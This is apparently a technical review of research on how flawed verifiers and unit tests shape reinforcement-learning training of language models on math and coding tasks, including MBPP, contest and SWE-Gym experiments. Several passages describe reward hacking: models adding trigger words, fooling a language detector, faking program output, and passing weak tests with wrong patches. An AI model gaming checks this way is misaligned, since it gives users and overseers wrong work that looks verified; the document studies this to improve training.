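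Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used a common way of formatting formulas, the models dropped that format and then improved almost as much as usual. In a more extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its text. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

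These models could learn despite the errors because other correct answers earned the reward. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects every answer in some area, the model has nothing to learn from there. A hidden test has the same effect on a task if it imports a function whose name the model can't guess.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. In one pattern, the verifier accepted any answer within a certain relative distance of the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, because the models had learned to get close. With nearly all rewards equal to 1, the advantages vanished and improvement stopped below the level reached in normal training.

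In another pattern, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and mostly went on to reason correctly, but they stopped improving early. Gupta and Joshi give their final accuracy as 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for training without errors. When the word was "python", the models wrote what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6% by the end of training.

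To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues collected answers that contained a given phrase and averaged the advantages a perfect verifier would have given them. A positive average means answers with the phrase tend to be better than the rest. They then trained OLMo with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative average led to collapse, because the reward reinforced phrases associated with wrong answers. Phrases with a positive average led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first, because learning to answer correctly also made them more common. Rare phrases with a negative average disappeared before they could do harm.

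One comparison contradicts the idea that J determines the outcome. Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range around the right answer so that only answers on one side passed. At the start of training, this verifier accepted fewer wrong answers and just as many correct ones, so its J was higher. But the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. With the full range, errors on both sides had roughly balanced each other, while one-sided errors seem to have taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

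An occasional check with a perfect verifier helped in some cases. With one every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required one every second step, and even then the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Egashira and colleagues inserted these patterns by hand and list code generation among the areas that still need testing. By analogy, tests that accept almost correct programs resemble the range of accepted answers, so one would expect a plateau. Tests that a model can pass with a table of memorized answers are more like the "python" pattern, because the model can write the table instead of solving the task.

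Systematic false positives were clearly more harmful than systematic false negatives in the arithmetic experiments. For random errors, Rad and colleagues' two runs with a J of 0.3 also suggest that false positives are worse, but the difference was only 1.4 points. Plesner and colleagues varied the two error rates separately, but their design could not show which error was worse. They made one random decision about false positives and one about false negatives for each whole group. When only one of the two errors occurred, all the attempts received the same reward and the model learned nothing from the group, so swapping the two rates had practically no effect on the distribution of advantages.

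### Correcting the reward

If random errors only weaken the signal, a developer who knows the error rates can try to restore it. Subtracting *b* from each reward and dividing by J gives a corrected reward that averages 1 for correct programs and 0 for wrong ones. With the faulty verifier from the first table, an accepted program would get a reward of (1 − 0.30)/0.65, or 1.08, and a rejected one −0.46. However, the corrected rewards vary more. When J is 0.1, the two possible rewards are 10 apart, so each wrong verdict causes a large error.

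Cai and colleagues proposed two corrections of this kind in 2025. As Gupta and Joshi describe them, the "backward" correction needs both error rates, while the "forward" correction needs only the rate of false negatives. A small verifier model can estimate that rate during training by rechecking about 10% of the rejected answers. Both corrections are applied after GRPO normalizes the rewards, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel them. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect as essentially a change in the learning rate.

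On math problems with injected false negatives that depended on answer format, the model scored 31.2 when trained with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Neither correction addresses a verifier that makes the same mistakes as the model. Gupta and Joshi report that when another team built faulty answer keys from a model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

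For test suites, the rates are hard to measure, as the widely differing estimates for repository patches show, and they change as the model learns. Rechecking rejected programs is more practical, but it does not identify wrong programs that passed. A correction based on average rates would not solve this problem even if both rates were known exactly. The correct `second_largest` program and the one that keeps duplicates receive the same reward, so their corrected rewards would also be the same.

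### Why random rewards can raise scores

A reward unrelated to correctness has a J of 0, and a model should learn nothing useful from it. Shao and colleagues found an exception in 2025. According to Gupta and Joshi, training the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on the newer problems of the 2025 AIME, an American math competition.

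Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can change the probability of each token. In their account, clipping strengthens habits the model already has, and this model had a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. This could happen because clipping restrains decreases in the probability of a likely token more than increases. For example, if the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 90% can hit the lower limit at 72%, but not the upper one, which would be 108%. Plesner and colleagues' calculations are consistent with this. With half of the grids flipped, the average update is zero inside the limits, but outside them it can pull the probability back.

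Others dispute the explanation. One group found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the Qwen model had probably already seen many of them. On a set of new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Another group calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to matter. It also found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, and attributed them to the strength of the model. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and settings.

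These results come from mathematics. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiment, training at a J of 0 raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. But in Plesner and colleagues' noisiest runs, a code model also gained from an uninformative test reward, probably by learning to finish its answers.

An improvement over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that the tests were good. Training the same model with different tests, or with random rewards, and comparing the results gives better evidence. In *EvolveCoder*, for example, training with the initial tests improved the model, but it might have done so even if those tests were poor. The further gains as Ruan and colleagues refined the tests are better evidence of test quality.

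## Does training on stronger tests help on self-contained problems?

The most direct way to measure the effect of better tests is to train one model twice on the same problems, changing only the tests that decide the reward. Zhang did this with short Python exercises and found almost no difference in how well the two trained models wrote code. On contest problems, He et al. and Wang et al. reported gains of up to 2.6 percentage points in single-attempt success rates. Neither team reports repeating its training runs, so chance could account for much of those gains.

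### The same exercises with different tests

In an audit of repository tasks, Rajan had named a controlled training comparison as the natural next step. Zhang published one for MBPP in July 2026. Zhang trained a small code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 MBPP tasks using GRPO with groups of eight attempts per task. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Both sets used the same tasks, 400 training steps and the same five random seeds.

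Zhang also preregistered the comparison, committing to the question, the measure and the threshold before seeing any results. The measure was the average pass rate on 292 tasks kept out of training, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, all graded with the extra tests. The original tests would count as no worse if the data ruled out a disadvantage of 1.5 points or more.

After 400 steps, the models trained with the extra tests were 0.20 points ahead. The 90% interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74, so the difference could be zero. With 95% confidence, it was below 0.75 points, half the threshold. Five other methods of calculating that bound gave values from 0.70 to 1.07.

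The bound is less reassuring when compared with the gain from training. Both versions improved on the untrained model by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain, and a loss of 1.5 would be about three quarters of it. Zhang acknowledges that five seeds can't reliably detect a true difference between 0.2 and 1.5 points. The experiment therefore rules out a large absolute loss, but the original tests may still have substantially reduced an already small gain.

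The training reward, by contrast, was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, with about 59% of attempts earning it, compared with 50% with the extra tests. A developer who watched only this number would have concluded that the original tests produced the better model. Zhang recommends judging progress on tasks outside the training set and considers more trustworthy measurement the main benefit of stronger tests at this scale.

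Zhang repeated the design with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, again fixing the criteria in advance. The upper bound stayed below 1.5 points overall for both models. For the Llama model, it exceeded 1.5 points on the MBPP tasks alone, where the results varied more from run to run.

### What the original tests rewarded

About 15% of the programs that earned reward from the original tests (2,821 programs) failed the extra ones. The audit described earlier confirmed only 47.57% of these as wrong, so about 7% of all rewarded programs were confirmed false positives.

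The figure fell from 68.84% under the first set of audit rules to 59.91% under a later one, as Zhang found more failures caused by faulty tests. The rules could only remove cases from the count of wrong programs, so revising them could not raise the figure. The same audit confirmed 45.37% for the DeepSeek model and 62.78% for the Llama model, whose failures Zhang examined less thoroughly.

Many of the other cases came from faults in MBPP+. One task asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution overwrites its record of the longest run instead of keeping the maximum, so 48 of the 102 extra tests have wrong expected answers. For `Aaa`, the expected answer is 0 instead of 1. No correct program could earn the reward for this task from the extra tests.

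Another task asks for the total length of the names in a list, leaving out those that start with a lowercase letter. The reference solution also leaves out names with a second capital letter, such as "McDonald", and programs that follow the description fail 38 of the 111 extra tests. In a third task, three inputs are decimals although the task requires whole numbers, so programs written for whole numbers crash.

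Both test suites in the comparison were therefore faulty. The extra tests removed false positives but added false negatives, which would reduce any advantage they gave in training.

### A check before training

Zhang also tested whether a developer could predict on which tasks wrong programs would earn reward. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task. Zhang took those that passed the original tests and calculated the share that failed the extra ones. Tasks with higher shares tended to be those where more apparent false positives earned reward during training. The rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly. It was 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty, and 0.81 and 0.70 for the other two models.

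The check flagged 77 of the 250 training tasks. On the flagged tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

Zhang says the check takes little effort because it requires only one round of sampling and no training. But it also requires the extra tests, which usually take the most effort. The correlation is also partly built in, because the same two test suites define both the prediction and the outcome. If an extra test is wrong, correct programs fail it both before and during training. The result shows that the two suites repeatedly give different results on the same tasks. This helps in choosing which tasks to inspect, but someone still has to find out which suite is wrong. About half of the apparent false positives came from 18 tasks, and on some of those the extra tests were wrong.

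Sixteen programs are also too few to clear a task. Training later produced disagreements on 74 tasks that the check had found clean.

A developer can also test a verifier without training a model. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated deliberately flawed answers for simple math, data-format and code verifiers and recorded which answers the verifiers accepted.

Another option is to have a strong model read the programs that pass. In an exploratory study, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score programs written by the two smaller replication models without running them. It scored a correct program higher than a confirmed false positive about 90% of the time. For programs it had written itself, the figure was 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The drop suggests that a model that easily catches a small model's mistakes may miss those of a stronger one. It doesn't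 show that models score their own programs more leniently, because the two sets of programs differed in other ways too.

### Did training make the errors more common?

The share of false positives among rewarded programs rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. It should have risen more if the model had learned to exploit the original tests. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made and did not teach it new ones.

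To test this, Zhang sampled new programs from the untrained models on 11 tasks where a characteristic wrong output kept earning reward. Among programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, that output was at least as common before training as after it on 9 of the 11 tasks. The programs also didn't converge on a single trick. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search found no signs of deliberate cheating.

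GRPO treats all passing programs in a group alike, so the danger is in groups where every passing program is wrong, because the update then favors only wrong code. This happened in 11.9% of the groups in which at least one program passed. On tasks where every program that passed in the initial check had failed the extra tests, only 14.9% of the groups with mixed rewards contained a correct solution, as judged by the extra tests, compared with 98.8% on clean tasks.

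So the reward could have made errors more common, but the runs may have been too short for this to happen. Zhang's counts imply 16 attempts per step, or about 6,400 per run. With 250 tasks, the model made only about 26 attempts at each, in three or four groups, so it had little opportunity to learn a mistake that earns reward on one particular task.

Zhang anticipated this objection and trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three new seeds for each version. The share of groups in which only false positives earned a reward did not grow for either model. The DeepSeek result is fairly informative, because the analysis would probably have detected a rise of about 3.5 points over the run. The Llama result is weaker, because the analysis would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. Even in these runs, each model made only about 50 attempts per task.

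The one hint of harm came from 47 MBPP tasks that were kept out of training and that the check also flagged. On these, the model trained with the extra tests was 1.60 points ahead, while on the other 81 there was practically no difference. But Zhang had not planned this analysis in advance, and five tasks contributed 60% of the gap. With the DeepSeek model, the difference was 1.39 points in the opposite direction.

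### Training on contest problems

He et al. compared TACO's tests with their own HardTests. They trained Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, with GRPO on about 5,000 problems that appear in both sets, once with each test suite, using an all-or-nothing reward. From each run, they kept the checkpoint from the first 100 steps with the highest reward on validation problems and measured how often it solved 105 LiveCodeBench problems in C++.

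The researchers also tried a simpler use of tests. They had Qwen3-4B write five solutions to each of 4,989 problems and used the HardTests tests to sort the solutions into correct and wrong. They then trained copies of the model to imitate one solution per problem, using only correct solutions, only wrong ones or a random mix.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
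| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |
| Imitation of correct solutions | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Imitation of a random mix | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Imitation of wrong solutions | 34.0% | 54.9% |

In single attempts, the model trained with HardTests scored 2.5 points higher than the one trained with TACO, but less than a point higher than the untrained model. Over ten attempts, the difference between HardTests and TACO was 7.6 points, or 68 problems solved instead of 60. He and colleagues also note that the validation reward was generally higher during the HardTests run. This is weak evidence if each run used its own tests for validation, because HardTests accepts more correct programs and would give the same model a higher reward.

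Wang and colleagues taught a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, to reason at length from examples, then compared further training on the original CodeContests tests with training on those of CodeContests+. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, replaces groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. To evaluate the models, they averaged the results of 15 attempts at LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025.

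The model trained with CodeContests+ did better at every level of difficulty. It solved 96.5% of easy problems versus 95.8%, 81.2% of medium ones versus 78.6%, and 34.0% of hard ones versus 32.9%. Wang and colleagues call the training advantage substantial, which is generous for gains of at most 2.6 points measured without repeated runs.

It is also unclear whether the two runs used the same problems. Wang and colleagues say they kept the problems the same to isolate the effect of the tests. But they also write that they trained on only the CodeContests+ problems whose tests correctly classify at least 90% of correct submissions and at least 90% of wrong ones, and compared this with training on the original CodeContests. If the second description is right, some of the gain could come from the choice of problems.

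### Why the results differ

Part of the difference may be chance. The spread of Zhang's results implies that the gap between one pair of runs had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. With an average gap of 0.2, a single pair could easily have shown a gap from −1 to 1.5. The contest experiments used other models and problems, so their variation may have been larger or smaller. The imitation results suggest that the variation was not negligible, because copying only wrong solutions gave a better single-attempt score than copying a mix of right and wrong ones. Still, when Ruan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, its scores rose with each of three rounds of test refinement, which would be unlikely if better tests had no effect.

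The contest runs also involved more training than their step counts suggest. He and colleagues used a batch size of 32, with 32 attempts per problem. If the batch size counts problems, 100 steps gave the model about 100,000 attempts, 16 times as many as one of Zhang's 400-step runs. But the model saw at most about 3,200 of the 5,000 problems in those steps, so it had little chance to learn errors specific to one problem. Any effect of the tests must have come from habits that carry over to new problems. Writing brute-force programs could be such a habit, since TACO's small inputs let many slow programs pass. The errors that MBPP's tests miss often concern a detail of one exercise, so learning them would do less harm on other problems.

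Zhang's grading could have hidden some of the effect, because it left almost no room for a difference on the tasks where the original tests seemed weakest. The check had found that most passing programs were false positives on 20 of the held-out tasks, and the untrained model never passed the extra tests on 17 of them. The source of the grading tests also differed between the experiments. LiveCodeBench has its own tests, separate from both suites in each contest comparison, while Zhang graded the models with extra tests from the same project that supplied the stronger reward. This should favor the models trained with extra tests, if anything, so it can't easily explain why they gained so little.

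Differences in difficulty and in the share of false positives are a more convincing explanation. About half of the model's attempts at the MBPP training tasks passed the extra tests, and the original tests accepted about 18% of the rest. If the errors were random, then by Rad and colleagues' formula the original tests would provide roughly 80% to 90% of a perfect verifier's training signal, depending on how many of the apparent false positives count as wrong. In a run that gained 2 points, the loss would be 0.2 to 0.4 points. A gap of 0.20 is to be expected from such a mild weakness, and it is little evidence about the effect of much weaker test suites.

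TACO's tests are much weaker than HardTests' on contest problems. Of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct programs that TACO's tests accepted, 39% were wrong, compared with 21% for HardTests. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, the shares were 12% and 7%. The shares for Qwen3-4B are uncertain because it wasn't one of these two models, but the figures show how much the benefit of better tests can depend on the model being trained.

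The contest suites also differ in how often they reject correct programs, which complicates the comparison. TACO's tests rejected 21% of the correct programs written by the 7-billion-parameter model and 25% of those written by GPT-4o, while HardTests rejected 8% and 4%. One problem requires dividing two numbers and allows an error of up to 0.001. A model's correct program printed ten decimal places, and TACO's tests rejected it because they compared the output as text. The original CodeContests tests were worse, rejecting nearly every correct submission on thousands of problems.

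MBPP's original tests rarely reject correct programs. In Zhang's runs with the extra tests, only 1.4% of the rewarded programs failed the original ones. Zhang's experiment therefore mainly measured the effect of removing false positives, while the contest experiments removed both false positives and false negatives. The gains in the contest experiments could come largely from rewarding correct programs that the older tests had rejected. Separating the two effects would require training on contest problems with new tests that correct only one kind of error, and repeating the run with several seeds.

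## Does training on audited tasks help on real software projects?

In the most careful comparison so far, Zhang and colleagues found that training on audited SWE-Gym tasks raised scores by two to three percentage points. Unlike the contest experiments, this study (separate from Zhang's MBPP experiment) treated the two kinds of test error separately. Removing tasks whose tests reject correct fixes helped, but adding tests that reject wrong fixes made no detectable difference. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a gain from stronger tests, but with only one run per setting.

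SWE-Gym is a public training collection of 2,438 tasks from real Python projects, each with a working environment and unit tests (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*).

### How the audit worked

After removing duplicates and unusable tasks, Zhang and colleagues audited the remaining 2,265 using models from two companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model judged whether each assertion (a single check, such as one `assert` line) in the fail-to-pass tests could reject a correct patch. The researchers gave each model the issue, the tests, the developers' fix and related code, but did not tell it how often any model had solved the task.

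If either model flagged an assertion, each model wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the developers' fix in the disputed detail. The task counted as a false negative only if such a patch failed the flagged assertion when the tests ran. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models disagreed or were unsure, the models reviewed each other's patches and debated the case, which cleared 171 of the tasks.

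Running the tests proves that they depend on the disputed detail. The alternative patches were also sound in most other respects, since 98.3% of them passed all the pass-to-pass tests. But running tests can't determine whether a patch reflects a reasonable reading of the issue. In a task from MONAI, a medical imaging library, a user reported that a function mishandled arrays with no dimensions, and the hidden test also used the plain integer 5 as input. In one model's assessment, integers went beyond the issue. The other model's assessment noted that the issue named the underlying cause and illustrated it with an integer. The models were similarly split on 128 of the tasks whose final verdict was false negative.

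To look for false positives, the researchers collected the distinct patches that an untrained 9-billion-parameter model had written and that had passed the tests. Both auditing models judged each patch without seeing the tests or the developers' fix. A patch counted as a false positive only if both models judged it wrong and a script confirmed the error. The script had to give the same output on the original code and on the developers' fix, but a different output with the patch, which shows that the patch broke something that used to work. An incorrect patch that repaired only half of a bug and broke nothing therefore didn't count.

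### What the audit found

Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions both models judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a correct fix. In about half of these, the tests required behavior not requested in the issue. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices were each a factor in about a fifth.

The faulty tests were concentrated in tasks that seemed too hard for the 9-billion-parameter model because it failed them on all eight attempts. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of these never-solved tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks that the model solved one to seven times. The contrast remained when the researchers counted only verdicts that both auditing models had confirmed (68% against 13%). It also appeared in labels that human annotators had given the same collection for another project, PAIChecker (61% against 21%).

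Where possible, Zhang and colleagues repaired a task by adding the missing requirement to its description. In a task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the hidden test required an exact error message. Once the description included that message, the number of successful attempts rose from zero to seven out of eight. Across 154 repaired tasks, the number of successes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight, while the average for 92 unchanged tasks was the same when measured again. The increase supports the audit's verdicts, but an added requirement can also make the task easier. In a DVC task, the new requirement named the method that the test called, which also revealed where to make the fix.

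Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed all the checks, which included a search for leaked solutions and a new audit. The researchers removed the other faulty tasks and released the remaining 1,087 as SWE-Gym-Verified. "Verified" means something different here than in SWE-bench Verified, because people checked only a sample of the verdicts.

Many passing patches were wrong at every level of difficulty. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches, 484 (26.1%) were confirmed false positives, and the share ranged from 19% to 36% depending on how often the model solved the task. Both auditing models labeled another 172 patches wrong but produced no working script to prove it. Both labeled the same patch correct in only about 37% of cases. The 26.1% is much higher than the 6.9% that Rajan found in the SWE-smith training data, but the two audits used different tasks, models and standards of proof.

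### How reliable are the verdicts?

Two of the researchers labeled 105 items without AI help and without knowing the verdicts. For 75 items, they decided whether the issue or the project's code determined what an assertion checks. Both found that 33 of the 45 flagged assertions checked something that neither determined. This included all 8 from tasks the model never solved but only 25 of the 37 (68%) from tasks it sometimes solved. Of the 30 assertions from tasks that had passed the audit, one researcher found 3 unfair and the other found 1.

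If about a third of the verdicts on sometimes-solved tasks are mistaken, the true rate there is closer to 13% than 20%. The difference from never-solved tasks would then be even larger than in the main figures.

The researchers also examined 15 of the confirmed false positives, and their two counts of wrong patches were 10 and 12. At those rates, between 17% and 21% of passing patches would be wrong instead of 26%, not counting incomplete fixes, which the audit leaves out. This correction is rough because it is based on only 15 cases. The auditing models also disagreed more about patches than about tests. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 1,088 of the 1,854 patches wrong, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged 705 wrong.

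To look for missed false negatives, Zhang and colleagues ran the full procedure of alternative patches and debate on 79 randomly chosen tasks that had been cleared. Only two received a false negative verdict, one of them contested. The comparison with the PAIChecker labels was less reassuring, because the audit found false negatives in 82% of the tasks that the annotators had marked as going beyond the issue, but also in 37% of the others. On sometimes-solved tasks, the figures were 46% and 25%. Some disagreement is natural because the annotators labeled whole tasks, while the models examined single assertions.

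The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model fees. Using a single model reading would be cheaper and might work nearly as well, since GPT-6.1 Sol's first reading matched the final verdict on 95% of tasks and Claude's on 91%. The final verdicts started from those readings, which explains some of the agreement. Nobody has yet tested whether tasks chosen by a single reading would train a model as well as tasks chosen by the full audit.

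### Rewarding a model for guessing the wording

One of the faulty tasks came from pandas. The issue was a request to deprecate passing JSON text directly to the function `read_json`, that is, to warn users that a later version would drop the feature. The issue didn't include the text of the warning, but the hidden test required the developers' exact wording, including the sentence "To read from a literal string, wrap it in a 'StringIO' object."

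In one group of eight training attempts, every patch added a warning. Two patches used the developers' wording for it and passed. Four others failed only the test of the warning, so the update favored the two matching patches over these four.

The researchers had detailed records of six such groups for this task. In these groups, 8 attempts earned the reward and 15 failed only the warning test. When the researchers removed the check on the wording, 11 of those 15 passed. The developers' sentence is in pandas's public code, so the model may have memorized it. If so, the test rewarded the model for reproducing the memorized sentence and penalized it for writing an equally useful warning in different words.

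### Why dropping unsolved tasks misses most of the harm

Developers often remove tasks that the model never solves, to save computing time. Unfair tests are concentrated in these tasks, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether this filter could replace an audit. They followed the faulty tasks through three training runs on the 512 original tasks, 142 of which had unfair tests that the audit had not been able to repair.

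Before training, the model had never solved 57 of the 142 tasks that did not pass the audit. These tasks accounted for 11.1% of all groups of attempts but only 0.9% of the groups that produced a gradient, because GRPO relies on differences in reward within a group, and there are none when every attempt fails. Training did little to help the model solve them. Attempts at these tasks earned a reward 0.8% of the time, compared with 7.6% for never-solved tasks that had passed the audit.

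Faulty never-solved tasks rarely produced a gradient, and when they did, it could push the model toward the wrong behavior. Another issue in moto asked for one function to return its results in pages, but the tests required a second function to do the same. Of 40 training attempts, 30 failed only the test of the second function, and the only attempt to earn a reward had changed both functions.

The model sometimes solved the other 85 faulty tasks. They made up 16.6% of the training set and 19.5% of the groups with a gradient, or 12.2% if both auditing models had to confirm the verdict. These errors can change the model, but a filter that removes only unsolved tasks keeps all of them. It removes 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the groups in which a faulty task produces a gradient.

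The researchers disabled the unfair assertions in the 20 of 85 tasks where this was possible, then reran the tests on attempts in these groups that had received no reward. About 30% of these failed attempts then passed, and 26 of the 49 groups with a gradient contained at least one attempt that now passed. Disabling any assertion would let some patches pass, including wrong ones. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened tests that nobody had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. The 30% is therefore weak evidence by itself that the failed attempts were correct. Stronger evidence is that each of the disabled assertions had already rejected a patch written to follow the issue.

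### Training on the audited tasks

A cleaner set of tasks may also be an easier one, which makes it hard to interpret the gains that *The Verification Horizon* reports from filtered training. Zhang and colleagues therefore made three sets of equal size and matched difficulty, and a fourth to test the usual filter. Each contained 512 tasks:

- The original set had 77 never-solved tasks and 435 sometimes-solved ones, with their original descriptions and tests.
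- The filtered set replaced the 77 never-solved tasks with more sometimes-solved ones.
- The audited set came from SWE-Gym-Verified and had the same mix of difficulty as the original set.
- The hardened set was the audited set with added tests against false positives.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B on each set for 80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task, using three random seeds. For each run, they kept the checkpoint that scored best on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They then measured its pass@1 on 397 other SWE-bench Verified tasks and on 638 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. None of these tasks came from a project in the training data.

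| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro V2 | Average gain over untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
| Filtered | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |
| Hardened | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 points |

The model trained on the audited set scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than the model trained on the original set. These differences are large compared with the gains from training on the original set, which were 1.4 points over the untrained model on SWE-bench Verified and none on SWE-bench Pro.

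Runs varied enough that the gains from the audited and original tasks overlapped on each benchmark. Averaged over both benchmarks, however, every audited run gained more (2.8 to 5.1 points) than every original run (0.4 to 2.3 points). If the two sets of tasks were equally good, all three audited runs would beat all three original runs about one time in 20. This is good evidence that auditing helped, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

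The difference emerged late in training. On the 100 tasks used to choose checkpoints, scores stayed close for the first 40 steps. Scores with the original set peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while those with the audited set ended at 53.0%. Choosing the best checkpoint avoided much of this decline in the original runs, so a developer who trained for 80 steps and used the final model would probably have seen a larger gap.

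The original set was also cleaner than the raw collection. The researchers had excluded duplicates, changes that annotators considered defective and issues that a model rated vague. They had also limited never-solved tasks to 15% of the set, compared with 54% of the pool it came from. Training on unscreened data could give worse results than training on the original set.

The evidence that filtering fails is weaker. One filtered run fell 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the original set. Filtering may have a small benefit that three runs can't establish. The audited set's lead over the filtered set is more reliable, since removing any single run still leaves a lead of at least 1.6 points.

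The filtered set had the most groups with a gradient, at 70.8%, followed by the audited set at 65.9% and the original set at 61.6%, so the audited set's advantage did not come from having more of them. One likely cause is that about a fifth of the groups with a gradient in both the original and filtered sets came from tasks with unfair tests. Another is that the audited set included hard tasks that the model could solve. Its never-solved tasks supplied 6.9% of the groups with a gradient, compared with 2.6% in the original set and none in the filtered set. The experiment changed both factors at once, so it can't separate their effects.

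The comparison also provides little evidence about whether repairing a task is better than removing it, because only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired description. The two sets shared 314 tasks, and most of the difference between them came from replacing faulty tasks with sound ones. Zhang and colleagues tested only one model, one algorithm and one source of tasks, so the gain could be larger or smaller with others.

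### Adding tests against wrong patches

For the hardened set, the researchers turned the scripts that had exposed false positives into tests. They kept a test only if it passed on the original code, on the developers' fix and on every other passing patch for that task, except confirmed false positives. This protected better against new false negatives than earlier efforts to strengthen repository tests, which often had only the developers' fix to check against.

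This caution limited how many errors the tests could catch. In a task from the data validation library pydantic, five of seven passing patches were false positives, and the researchers wrote a test for each. They then discarded four because they rejected patches that might be correct, and the remaining test caught only one of the five false positives. Another 81 tasks with false positives received no new tests, mostly because every other passing patch was also wrong, so the researchers couldn't confirm that a new test was fair. They ended up with 493 new tests on 143 of the 512 tasks. These tests caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of patches from training.

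Models trained on the hardened set scored 0.1 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than models trained on the audited set. The SWE-bench Pro difference depends on one run that gained 7.8 points over the untrained model, while the other two gained 1.8 and 1.1.

During training, the average reward on the 143 tasks was about 13 points lower with the new tests. Nearly all of this drop came from stricter grading, rather than from the tests making learning harder. When Zhang and colleagues applied the new tests to patches from two runs that had trained without them, the reward fell by 13.2 and 14.5 points. The model trained with the new tests had hardly learned to avoid the errors they catch, since it passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the model trained without them.

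This may be because the new tests seldom changed a reward. A 13-point drop on 143 tasks amounts to fewer than 4% of all attempts in the set. The model also made only about 20 attempts at each task, so it had few chances to learn what the new tests required.

Benchmark scores could hide a benefit, since the benchmarks also have weak tests. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and its patches pass the tests on 60 of them, but only 45 of those patches are correct. If better training turns 10 of the 15 wrong patches into correct ones, the score is still 60%. If the model's patches for those 10 tasks fail the tests instead, the score falls to 50%, even though fewer wrong patches now pass. A fair comparison would have to check whether the passing patches are correct. The small change on the training tasks suggests that any hidden benefit was modest in these runs.

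### Why Arctic-SWE found a benefit

Liu and colleagues, a team led by the data company Snowflake, started with 21,099 tasks from three public collections, of which 17,861 passed the standard check on the old code and the developers' fix. An agent based on the model Qwen3.8-27B wrote plausible wrong patches and unusual correct ones, then ran the tests on both. It found the tests too loose on 30.0% of the 17,861 tasks and too strict on another 17.6%. In a task from the image library Pillow, the only test of the fix called a function that should invert an image but didn't check the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned the full reward.

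The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,500 tasks that the agent had accepted and compared the results with training on 7,500 others. The accepted tasks gave better results at all five checkpoints. However, the agent had rejected about 91% of the comparison tasks, whereas an ordinary sample would have contained many good ones. The comparison shows that the agent could tell better tasks from worse ones, but it probably overstates how much a developer would gain by filtering an ordinary collection.

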